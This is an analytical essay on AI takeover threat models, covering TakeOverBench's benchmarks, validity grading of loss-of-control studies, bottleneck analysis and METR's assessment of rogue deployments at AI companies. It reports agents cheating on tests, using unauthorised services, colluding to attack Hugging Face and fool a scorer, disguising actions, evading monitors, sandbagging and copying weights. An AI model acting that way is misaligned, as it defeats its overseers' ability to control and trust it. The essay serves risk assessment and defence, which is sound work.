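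They started from the nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed, reviewed dozens of public benchmarks, and matched what they considered the best ones to the capabilities. They then wrote four takeover scenarios and decided which capabilities each requires:

- AI takes over with weapons of mass destruction. This requires seven capabilities, including situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offense and self-proliferation.
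- AI takes over by persuasion and manipulation. This requires six, including the same four.
- AI takes over by improving itself. This requires only AI development.
- AI systems in powerful positions collude. This requires long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy.

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities. This claim is stronger than those of Baum or Uuk and colleagues, who don't treat a list of capabilities as sufficient. The claim also leaves out the AIs' access and goals.

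The table gives the scores in TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* as they stood in spring 2026.

| Capability | Benchmark | Best score | Model | Months without an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI development | MLE-bench | 61% | Gemini 3 Pro, in a research agent | 4 |
| Biological weapons | Virology Capability Test | 48% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Chemical weapons | ChemBench | 66% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
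| Cyber-offense | CyBench | 55% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 |
| Long-horizon planning | METR's time horizon | 12% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | MakeMeSay | 60% | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 |
| Political strategy | ForecastBench | 23% | GPT-5 | 7 |
| Self-proliferation | RepliBench | 68% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 |
| Situational awareness | Situational Awareness Dataset | 85% | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 |

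The nine benchmarks don't match the nine capabilities one to one. Weapons acquisition has two benchmarks. Deception has none, which is a serious gap for a site with a scenario about manipulation.

TakeOverBench.com shows the age of each score because benchmarks date quickly. Otto (2026), in *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, complained that nobody had run RepliBench for almost a year and called for more testing of new models. A year can matter a great deal, since the Claude models in Palisade's replication test improved steeply within nine months, and the RepliBench score comes from a model older than any of them. The "best" score is also only the best published score. A contributor who collected the data said that the latest CyBench results came from documents that developers release with Claude and Grok models, and that Google had published no virology score for Gemini 3 Pro.

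### Forecasting as a test of political strategy

TakeOverBench's *Political strategy* page pairs the skill of gaining influence among competing actors with ForecastBench, in which models give probabilities for future events. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the questions come from prediction markets and from databases, including ones on armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices.

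A forecaster needs to predict what will happen, while a political strategist needs to bring about an outcome that opponents are trying to prevent. The two skills overlap because a good strategist has to anticipate other people's moves, but someone could predict an election perfectly and have no idea how to win one. Influence also requires more than skill. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of AI-written propaganda, which achieves little without an audience.

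ForecastBench may not measure a model's own forecasting. The entry that scored 23 per cent, like nearly all the leading entries, had been given the crowd's forecast with each question. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 21 per cent with the crowd forecast and 6 per cent without it, and OpenAI's o3 scored 20 per cent with it and 8 per cent without. The best entry without the crowd forecast scored 12 per cent. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that an entrant can get a decent result just by looking up market prices, and that every question has a yes-or-no answer.

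Researchers grade forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. TakeOverBench converts this to a scale that is also relative, with the best forecaster in the dataset at 100 per cent and the worst at 0. Suppose the best has a Brier score of 0.10, the worst 0.25 and a model 0.20. If the scale is evenly spaced, the model gets 33 per cent. If a new forecaster then achieves 0.05, the model drops to 25 per cent even though its Brier score hasn't changed.

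TakeOverBench acknowledges that the benchmark "does not directly measure political strategy" but reports finding nothing more suitable. It considers games modelled on diplomacy but questions how well these correspond to real politics. The low score offers little reassurance, because someone skilled at politics could easily be bad at predicting share prices.

### A word game as a test of persuasion

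In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a codeword during a natural conversation. It has to steer its target without revealing the purpose, as would an AI seeking unwitting human helpers. But the target loses nothing by saying a word, while the helpers in step 3 might have to risk their jobs or break the law, and keep doing so for months.

The target in the persuasion game is also a model, and TakeOverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* page includes a warning that persuading models may be qualitatively different from persuading people. TakeOverBench uses the game mainly because OpenAI used it. Studies with human participants have better external validity, but they seldom compare many models, which makes them less useful for a chart of progress.

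The scores are also imprecise. UK Government BEIS published a trial run of the game in which GPT-4o played once with each of 20 codewords. It won 35 per cent of the games and lost 30 per cent. Another 20 per cent involved a rule violation, and in the remaining 15 per cent the other player noticed the manipulation. With so few games, GPT-4o's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 57 per cent. TakeOverBench lists seven models, and all their scores are multiples of 5 per cent, which is consistent with 20 games each. If each model did play 20 games, Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 60 per cent, won two more games than GPT-4o Mini, at 50 per cent.

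Tests on people would be better, and TakeOverBench's authors ask researchers to run them regularly in a controlled and ethical way.

### Software tasks as a test of planning

The third pairing is the strongest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when a model succeeds at it half the time. METR counts only coherent tasks that are hard to split up. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, but debugging a complex system might take many hours because each repair exposes a new fault. Keeping track of such work is part of planning.

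TakeOverBench originally set its 100 per cent mark at a time horizon of 8 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), would have scored 60 per cent. On launch day, Thomas Kwa objected that METR did not consider 8 hours enough for a takeover and used 40 hours as a "working lower bound". He then described the 40-hour figure more cautiously, as an initial guess at a warning threshold for rogue replication and for a tenfold boost to AI research. He didn't know exactly why METR had chosen 40, but pointed out that people can't start a viable company with a plan that takes only about a week. The contributor who collected the data agreed that 8 hours was somewhat arbitrary. A week later the site switched to 40 hours, which lowered the model's score to 12 per cent.

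Neither figure shows how close the model was to the threshold. METR had found that time horizons double about every four months, and 4 hours 50 minutes is about three doublings short of 40 hours, so at 12 per cent the threshold was roughly a year away. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, which is close to 100 per cent on the revised scale.

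Doubling the length of task that AI can complete is harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that all measures of AI capability lack the equal-sized units that temperature scales have.

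The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent. The 40-hour mark was also far beyond what the tasks of the time could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR has since added longer tasks, but in November *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described capabilities as getting harder to measure.

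The main doubt is whether success at these tasks carries over to a takeover. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Shevlane and colleagues include adapting to adversaries in their definition of long-horizon planning. A plan to keep hidden copies running would face adversaries, and there would be no predefined correct answers to check it against.

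Models do worse when people judge their work than when automatic tests do. In METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a manual review. The gap has narrowed for some kinds of work but remains. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two in the title, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

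### What the site's percentages mean

A percentage on TakeOverBench can be a share of correct answers, a position between the worst and best forecasters, or a fraction of 40 hours. When a reader asked whether a projected score of 100 per cent meant that the authors expected a takeover, Otto replied "Not really", explaining that nobody knows how capable AI must be for a takeover to become possible. He added that researchers have barely analysed takeover scenarios scientifically. The Existential Risk Observatory planned to study these scenarios with MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, then look for danger thresholds, and finally ask whether current benchmarks can detect those thresholds.

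This is candid, but hard to reconcile with the site's claim that the listed capabilities make a takeover possible. Without a threshold, a reader can't tell when an AI has a capability.

Publishing scores could also distort them if developers train models to do well on the tracked benchmarks. A reader of *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* on the forum LessWrong raised this concern. The reply was that developers have little commercial reason to make models better at things like bioweapons, and already compete on commercially useful benchmarks such as METR's. TakeOverBench is therefore unlikely to cause the distortion, but the existing competition may already have distorted the planning score.

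### How Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies

Uuk and colleagues graded their 19 studies of eight properties linked to loss of control on construct, content and external validity. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments. Three authors independently graded each kind of validity in each assessment as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority grade counted.

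A fixed rule turned the three grades into a judgement on each assessment:

- If any grade is "insufficient", the evidence is "speculative".
- If at least two grades are "reasonable" and none is "insufficient", the property is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on which way the evidence points.
- Otherwise the property is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible".

A property gets a "highly" verdict if at least one study reaches that level and no sound study contradicts it. It gets a "weakly" verdict if the better evidence mostly points one way, and "speculative" if the evidence is split or every study is speculative. The last two columns show how the verdict might change with stricter or more generous graders.

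| Property | Studies for | Studies against | Verdict | Stricter grading | More generous grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 1 | 1 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
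| Reward hacking | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

As many studies support situational awareness as oppose it, but one of the supporting studies was only speculative, while one of the opposing studies was the only one of the 19 graded "highly". Strategic deception has the broadest support, though in most of the experiments researchers had prompted or strongly steered the models towards deceiving. One of the two self-preservation studies had a similar weakness, because a harmful act was the model's only way to protect its goal. For reward hacking, models that had learned to exploit simpler flaws rewrote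 their own reward in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, but further training didn't eliminate the behaviour.

Seven of the 25 assessments were rated "reasonable" for construct validity, one for content validity and none for external validity. Researchers are evidently better at testing a relevant skill than at covering all of it or testing it realistically.

All three graders agreed on 60 per cent of the 75 grades, and two of the three agreed on all but one of the rest. About 79 per cent of their individual ratings were "proceed with caution", so they would often have agreed by chance. A standard measure that corrects for chance gives 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, and one designed for lopsided ratings gives 0.67. No model assigned grades, but the graders saw some of the same AI-generated comments on the studies, so their judgements were not fully independent.

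The papers behind three of TakeOverBench's benchmarks are among the 19. The original time-horizon paper counted as evidence of agency, but was rated "proceed with caution" on all three kinds of validity. RepliBench counted as evidence against autonomous replication, and the Situational Awareness Dataset as evidence against situational awareness, because the models of the time scored too low. TakeOverBench now shows scores of 68 per cent on RepliBench and 85 per cent on the Situational Awareness Dataset. The higher scores at least weaken the evidence against the two properties, but don't settle whether the benchmarks measure them. Results on the Situational Awareness Dataset correlate moderately with a test of general knowledge, so a higher score may partly reflect a more capable model rather than a more self-aware one.

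An analyst can't put "weakly plausible" into a fault tree, because it describes evidence rather than probability. A property could be almost certain to exist and still be "weakly plausible" because researchers had tested it only in artificial conditions. Better experiments could raise the verdict to "highly plausible" without any change in the models. Uuk and colleagues also decline to combine the eight verdicts into one for loss of control. When they call loss of control "weakly plausible", they are summarising the evidence for the separate properties.

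The search for studies ended in August 2025. Uuk and colleagues cite later research in their discussion but did not grade it, so Palisade's replication results and the cyber-test incidents of 2026 did not affect the verdicts. Other researchers could grade newer studies by the same published rule, but they would need to watch for selection bias, because the 19 studies were chosen partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than null results.

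### Passing the parts and failing the whole

Uuk and colleagues note that most studies test each property in isolation, while in reality the properties interact. A test of one step also usually starts from a clean setup the testers prepared, rather than with problems an earlier step might have left, such as a half-configured server or a suspicious helper.

CSIS describes a case from biology in which writing down the steps of a procedure and carrying them out were different skills. In one study, people without expertise who used a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task.

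Testing steps separately can also underestimate a system that finds a shortcut past steps it would fail. For instance, tests of complete cyberattacks gave a much higher estimate of success than multiplying the success rates for the separate stages did.

The best remedy is to test whole sequences and count how many succeed, as Palisade did for breaking into a server and installing a copy. When testing a full sequence is impractical, testers can join two or three neighbouring steps and have the agent start each step from the real results of the one before. CSIS also recommends reporting which human interventions and physical obstacles remain, so readers can see which parts of the sequence the test left out.

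### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises it is being tested may seem safer than it is. It may deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it otherwise would on a test of its behaviour.

Two of the 19 studies bear directly on this. One found that models often detect when researchers are evaluating them, and the other found that models can underperform strategically. Uuk and colleagues graded both "speculative" for insufficient construct validity. In the first study, the models might have memorized public benchmarks during training. That is a good reason to doubt that they understand their situation, but a model that has memorized a benchmark can deliberately underperform on it just as well as one that infers it is being tested.

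Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 partly to get the answers to their test. METR uses software to flag runs in which a model may have cheated, and several people then check those runs.

No remedy is fully reliable, but the best available one combines unpublished tasks with a review of the model's written reasoning and information from the developer about how it trained the model. METR did the last two for GPT-5 in 2025. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident in its results, but METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Uuk and colleagues recommend detecting deception by observing what models do rather than asking them about themselves. Testers can also give a model harmless tasks that need the same skills as the dangerous ones. If it does much worse on the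 dangerous versions, it may be holding back.

### Abilities too dangerous to test realistically

The most realistic test of autonomous replication would be to release an agent on the internet and see whether anyone could stop it. For political manipulation, it would be to let a model interfere in an election. No responsible researcher would do either, so Uuk and colleagues think high external validity may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties. Such a property could still reach "highly plausible" under their rule, which requires only two "reasonable" grades out of three. But a study of it would need excellent construct and content validity, which only one of the 25 assessments had.

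Making tests more realistic also makes them riskier. A cyber test needs something like a real network, and in 2026 several such tests led to attacks on real companies. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot perfectly reproduce real settings, and that after these containment failures, testers should not try to make them do so.

Researchers can get closer to measuring the skill a scenario needs by using closed copies of real systems, secure laboratories, and volunteers who have agreed to let a model try to persuade them. CSIS wants the US Congress to fund some of these facilities. For what these tests can't show, the best evidence comes from monitoring models in ordinary use and reporting what goes wrong. The intrusion at Hugging Face showed what agents can do to a defended company more convincingly than any sandbox test could. Uuk and colleagues also support incident reporting, but warn that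 people might not notice the most severe incidents, or might notice them too late to recover.

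## Finding the capability that holds a scenario back

A scenario that requires several capabilities becomes possible only when an AI has all of them, so a model can improve on most benchmarks without bringing the scenario any closer. The bottleneck is the required capability that an AI acquires last on the easiest route. Testers who identify it know which test result should worry them most.

### The rule and a worked example

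Suppose that AI progress comes in numbered levels, like successive generations of models. Hacking good enough for a takeover arrives at level 2, persuasion at level 4, strategy at level 7 and robotics at level 9. There are two routes:

- Route 1 requires hacking, persuasion and strategy.
- Route 2 requires hacking, persuasion and robotics.

A route opens when its last required skill arrives, and the scenario opens when its first route does. If a(s) is the level at which skill s arrives, the rule is:

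opening level = minimum over routes of (maximum of a(s) over the skills on that route)

Here that is min(max(2, 4, 7), max(2, 4, 9)) = min(7, 9) = 7, and strategy is the limiting capability. The table shows how the result changes if one skill arrives earlier or later.

| Change | Route 1 opens at | Route 2 opens at | Scenario opens at | Limiting capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 | 7 | Strategy |
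| Hacking arrives at 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 | Strategy |
| Robotics arrives at 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | Strategy |
| Robotics arrives at 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | Robotics |
| Strategy arrives at 3 | 4 | 9 | 4 | Persuasion |
| Strategy arrives at 12 | 12 | 9 | 9 | Robotics |

If the AI gains strategy four levels early, the scenario opens only three levels early, because the AI still has to wait for persuasion. A five-level delay in strategy postpones the scenario by only two levels, since route 2 opens at level 9 regardless. Both routes require persuasion, so no change to strategy or robotics can open the scenario before level 4.

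Nobody knows the arrival levels exactly, and putting best guesses into the formula gives a biased answer. Suppose a route requires two skills, and each independently has an even chance of arriving at level 4 or level 8, so each arrives at level 6 on average. The route opens at level 4 only if both skills arrive early, which has a one in four chance. Otherwise it opens at level 8, so the average is level 7. If either skill were enough, the scenario would open at level 4 unless both arrived late, and the average would be level 5. An analyst who used level 6 for every skill would expect routes with many requirements to open earlier than they do on average, and scenarios with many routes to open later.

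An open route means only that an AI has the skills. It would still need access and a reason to try.

### What METR found inside four AI companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report comes closest to applying this rule to real systems, though METR doesn't put it in these terms. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a rogue deployment and make it hard to remove. It could read the internal models' unedited reasoning, and the companies shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. Because METR assessed companies instead of individual models, it can repeat the exercise periodically without waiting for a product launch.

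METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means are the harmful actions that agents could take, motive is whether they might attempt them, and opportunity is whether the attempts could succeed given the company's safeguards. Means correspond to capability and motive to propensity, while opportunity covers both affordances and the defences around them.

The evidence of motive came mostly from cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one very hard programming task, according to *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a video by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that also covers AI risk. In another case, the model was instructed to use a particular AI service, but the account had run out of credit, so the model found and used a free alternative online. Unauthorised computing power could also help agents, since they often have to finish a task within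 a computing budget. But METR knew of no agent outside artificial scenarios that had taken egregious actions to gain *long-term* power.

Agents could obtain roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for, run other agents on it and hide this from casual oversight. METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. Agents couldn't have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

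The difference lies in which skills each deployment requires. METR tested agents on six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure. Agents were strong at engineering tasks whose progress is easy to check, such as finding software flaws or making programs run faster. They completed projects of this kind that would take human experts days or weeks. In MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with Epoch AI, agents recreated complex programs in another programming language without seeing the original code.

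Agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling opponents. A METR researcher collected 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for evading Anthropic's monitoring, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. As 80,000 Hours points out, inventing a good strategy is presumably harder than recognising one. Agents that tried to hide something sometimes disguised it in ways that made it more conspicuous, or gave inconsistent explanations.

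They also had trouble with ordinary business. Claude Opus 4.7 had four days, internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as possible, and earned nothing in any of four runs. In an experiment by the company Andon Labs, an AI running a San Francisco shop ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them up for sale. Its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days.

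METR noticed that agents did worst on tasks where they couldn't improve through many small attempts with quick feedback on each. An agent speeding up a program can time it after every change, but an agent hiding from investigators may get no feedback until they find it. Lack of feedback also makes skills like hiding harder to train.

Applying the rule to these findings gives a clear answer for small deployments and a less precise one for robust deployments. A small deployment mainly requires engineering, which AI systems could already do. A robust one also requires strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of opponents, which they still lacked, and METR's evidence doesn't show which of these they will acquire last. If all three are weak for the same reason, AI systems may acquire them at about the same time, and the limiting capability would be something more general, perhaps the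 ability to do well without quick feedback.

METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misaligned model, and could get past the monitoring with modest effort. The models struggled even when he helped them, so at the time the main obstacle seems to have been a lack of skill rather than access. However, Rein had the advantage of thinking in private. METR says that the models had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had read his notes.

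The companies in the pilot had no right to approve METR's report, but they could influence it by redacting non-public information or withdrawing without a public announcement. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Any resulting bias probably makes the companies look safer than they were, so it casts more doubt on the finding that robust deployments were unachievable than on the finding that small ones were plausible.

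### Evidence since the spring

METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. Its publications that autumn covered companies individually. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments.

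Two reports on Anthropic followed in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is harder for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Both reports are about AI speeding up research, so neither repeats the spring assessment of how robust a rogue deployment could be.

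Judgement still lagged behind coding eight months after the four-company assessment. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published a capability update with more open-ended tasks than METR's earlier tests. Newsroom America reports that on one of these tasks, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring philosophical arguments is a poor proxy for outwitting investigators, but both lack the automatic checks that make programming easy to practise.

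### Doing without the missing skill

An AI that lacks a skill may find a substitute for it. In the worked example, an AI that can't control robots could pay people to do the physical work. If it can earn enough money from level 5 onwards, the scenario becomes possible at level 5 through a route that requires hacking, persuasion and earning money. That is two levels earlier than the analyst calculated. The rule still holds, but the analyst left out a route, which is easy to do when the route relies on a substitute.

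Substitutes for a missing capability have their own requirements. An agent that earns nothing in four attempts can't hire many people unless it steals the money. An agent that does hire people must also manage them and stop them from reporting it. Good judgement is especially difficult to hire, because a model that can't tell effective strategies from ineffective ones also can't tell which of a consultant's proposals are good.

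Large numbers of copies may compensate for some weaknesses. The best evidence is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had formed large teams. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on their main message board in under a week. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find only a few agents that had escaped separately.

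The agents had already found a general way to work out the answers to their test, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they got the answers. So they started several research projects on fooling the scorer, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. Some agents risked failing their own task to run an experiment that would help the others. An agent working alone would have had much less to gain from such an experiment.

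Agents can also benefit from repeated attempts, even when each attempt ends badly. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) counts three groups of agents at OpenAI over about three months, each new group emerging after the previous one was gone. The second attacked Hugging Face, and the third took over part of OpenAI's systems.

More attempts help most when an agent can tell which one worked. If a thousand agents look for a software flaw, only one has to find it, because it can then show the others that the flaw is exploitable. Generating many plans for surviving an investigation helps much less if no agent can tell which plans are good.

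Voting doesn't solve this when each voter is barely better than chance. Suppose 101 agents vote on which of two plans is better, and each is independently right 51 per cent of the time. The majority is right only about 58 per cent of the time. If each agent were right 70 per cent of the time, the majority would almost never be wrong. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so even then a vote would help less than this calculation suggests.

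An AI could also make up for a missing skill by waiting. The rule treats a route as closed until every skill has arrived, but an AI could complete the early steps and leave the rest to better models. Cotra describes a path in which agents establish a lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, bring later and more capable models into it, and weaken the company's security. Meanwhile, the company hands more and more of its work to AI, and governments and armies come to depend on its systems. The scenario still opens only when the last skill arrives, but by then the AI may have finished the earlier steps, leaving people less time to respond than the opening level suggests.

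### Where one weak step spoils the whole

Economists have studied the opposite case, in which nothing can make up for a weak step. In 1993 Michael Kremer published the O-ring theory, which he named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Each of the n tasks in a production process has a quality q between 0 and 1. Leaving aside machinery and other capital, the expected output is:

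output = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

B is the output per worker if everyone does their task perfectly. Kremer assumes that several mediocre workers can't replace one good worker at a task.

Suppose an AI has a quality of 0.9 at hacking, 0.8 at persuasion and 0.2 at strategy. Kremer's model multiplies these to get 0.144. Adding 0.1 to hacking raises the product to 0.16, while adding 0.1 to strategy raises it to 0.216. The weakest skill matters most, as it does under the limiting-capability rule, and the product can't exceed 0.2 until strategy improves. But every improvement raises the product in Kremer's model, whereas under the rule better hacking makes no difference once it is good enough. The rule suits skills with a clear threshold, such as being able to install a working copy. Kremer's model is better for skills that an AI can perform with varying degrees of reliability.

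Keeping a rogue deployment hidden resembles Kremer's case. 80,000 Hours describes a long chain of tasks in which one serious mistake could expose the agent. The agent has to keep its access, maintain backup copies and leave consistent records in case anyone investigates.

Suppose hiding takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. If any mistake exposes it, its chance of success is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent. If it gets three independent tries at each step and can fail without consequences, its chance rises to about 99 per cent. Retries can therefore make up for a lack of skill much more easily when an agent is breaking into a poorly watched server than when it is hiding from a company that is looking for it.

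A bottleneck can also disappear suddenly. In the same calculation, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, with no retries, has a 61 per cent chance of completing all 50. A tester who measured only single steps would see a rise from 95 to 99 per cent and might consider it minor.

Other production models allow partial substitution. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model of AI research in which researchers' labour and the computing power for their experiments are about equally important. The rate of progress is proportional to the square root of labour times computing power, so doubling the rate with no extra computing power takes four times as much labour. This model multiplies its inputs, as Kremer's does, but they have no upper limit, so enough labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power. In Kremer's model,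 quality can't exceed 1, so even perfect hacking can't make up for bad strategy.

Before naming a limiting capability, an analyst has to decide how well the AI could make up for a missing skill by other means at each step. A skill isn't limiting if the AI can easily replace it. If replacing it would take a lot of money or computing power, that resource may be the real limit.

### Copying the weights

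A writer who described a takeover by AI concluded that, as long as AI remains at about human level, copying a model's weights to other data centres is a crucial step in almost any takeover. In the story, a company trains a roughly human-level model to maximise profit, and the model turns to theft and copies itself to another data centre. The developers discover this and have the original data centre's power cut off, but by then copies are running in China, Iran and Europe, and the American government struggles to get them shut down. If copying is that important, protecting the weights from the model itself could be a very effective defence.

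This conclusion comes from writing one story rather than testing a model, and it differs from METR's claim. A crucial step appears in nearly every route, whereas the limiting capability is the last one models gain. In the worked example, hacking is crucial because both routes require it, but models gain it first, so it isn't the limiting capability. Palisade's tests showed that some models can already copy their own weights between poorly defended machines, but copying weights out of a well-defended company is much harder. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require a second person to approve access to the weights, so a model would have to deceive or persuade someone, or find a way around the rule.

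Some routes may also avoid copying the weights. A reader of the story suggested that the software directing an AI agent could run on an ordinary server and use commercial models over the internet, though the models' provider could cut the agent off if it noticed. On the path Cotra describes, the agents stay inside the company, which keeps supplying them with computing power. Protecting the weights would then stop the AI from spreading but leave it where it does the most damage. This is still valuable, because an AI confined to one company's machines is easier to shut down.

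### Why the limit changes

When AI gains the capability that was holding a scenario back, either another capability becomes the limit or the scenario becomes possible. In the worked example, if strategic ability arrives early, persuasion becomes the limit. Something similar happened in Palisade's replication tests, where the main obstacle for Claude Opus 4 was installing a working copy, and for Claude Opus 4.6 it would probably be finding suitable machines outside the laboratory.

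Forecasters have trouble predicting when this will happen. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March that already looked much too low, as Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Claude Opus 4.6 had been released with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long.

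Benchmark progress can also make a limit seem to have disappeared when it hasn't. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's results with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being much messier than benchmark tasks. A takeover would be messy too, so the companies' figures may be a better guide to strategic skill. However, they measure useful work rather than work against an opponent.

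Commercial demand affects which limits last. AI companies strongly want models that can make a long-term plan, notice when it is failing and adjust it, because these skills are also useful for ordinary work. Nobody knows whether more of the current kind of training will be enough to produce these skills or whether new methods are needed. Companies have no such reason to make their models stealthier, but they may do so by accident when training rewards cheating that nobody notices.

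Agents may have become stealthier since the spring. In the Hugging Face incident, Cotra and the other investigators found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The attempts were small and fairly obvious, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not human investigators. Even so, they were the most sophisticated efforts to cover up misbehaviour that Cotra had seen from agents. In August Cotra wrote that within six months leading agents would probably be able to establish a covert, lasting rogue deployment.

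Defenders can also change which capability is limiting, because the skill a step requires depends on the defences the AI faces. If a company starts checking its computing bills against approved projects, hiding a deployment takes more skill, and stealth may become the limiting capability again. If the company then gives its agents broader permissions, some steps may require hardly any skill. An analyst should therefore reassess the limiting capability when defences change, as well as when a new model appears.

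The reassessments may need to become more frequent. Cotra reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the previous twelve months. At twice the speed, a skill that seemed two years away would arrive in one. An AI that is good enough at AI research might also be able to develop whichever skill is still missing.

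## AI research ability as a source of the other capabilities

An AI that lacks a skill might be able to develop it, or build another AI that has it. If this works for every skill, a takeover requires only one capability, AI research, as in TakeOverBench's scenario *AI takes over by self-improving*. The rest of the decomposition would then be unnecessary, because an analyst would need to know only when AI can improve AI, not when it will be capable of persuasion or strategy.

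### From Good's machine to Bostrom's superpowers

The mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. People now usually call this process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people directing each step.

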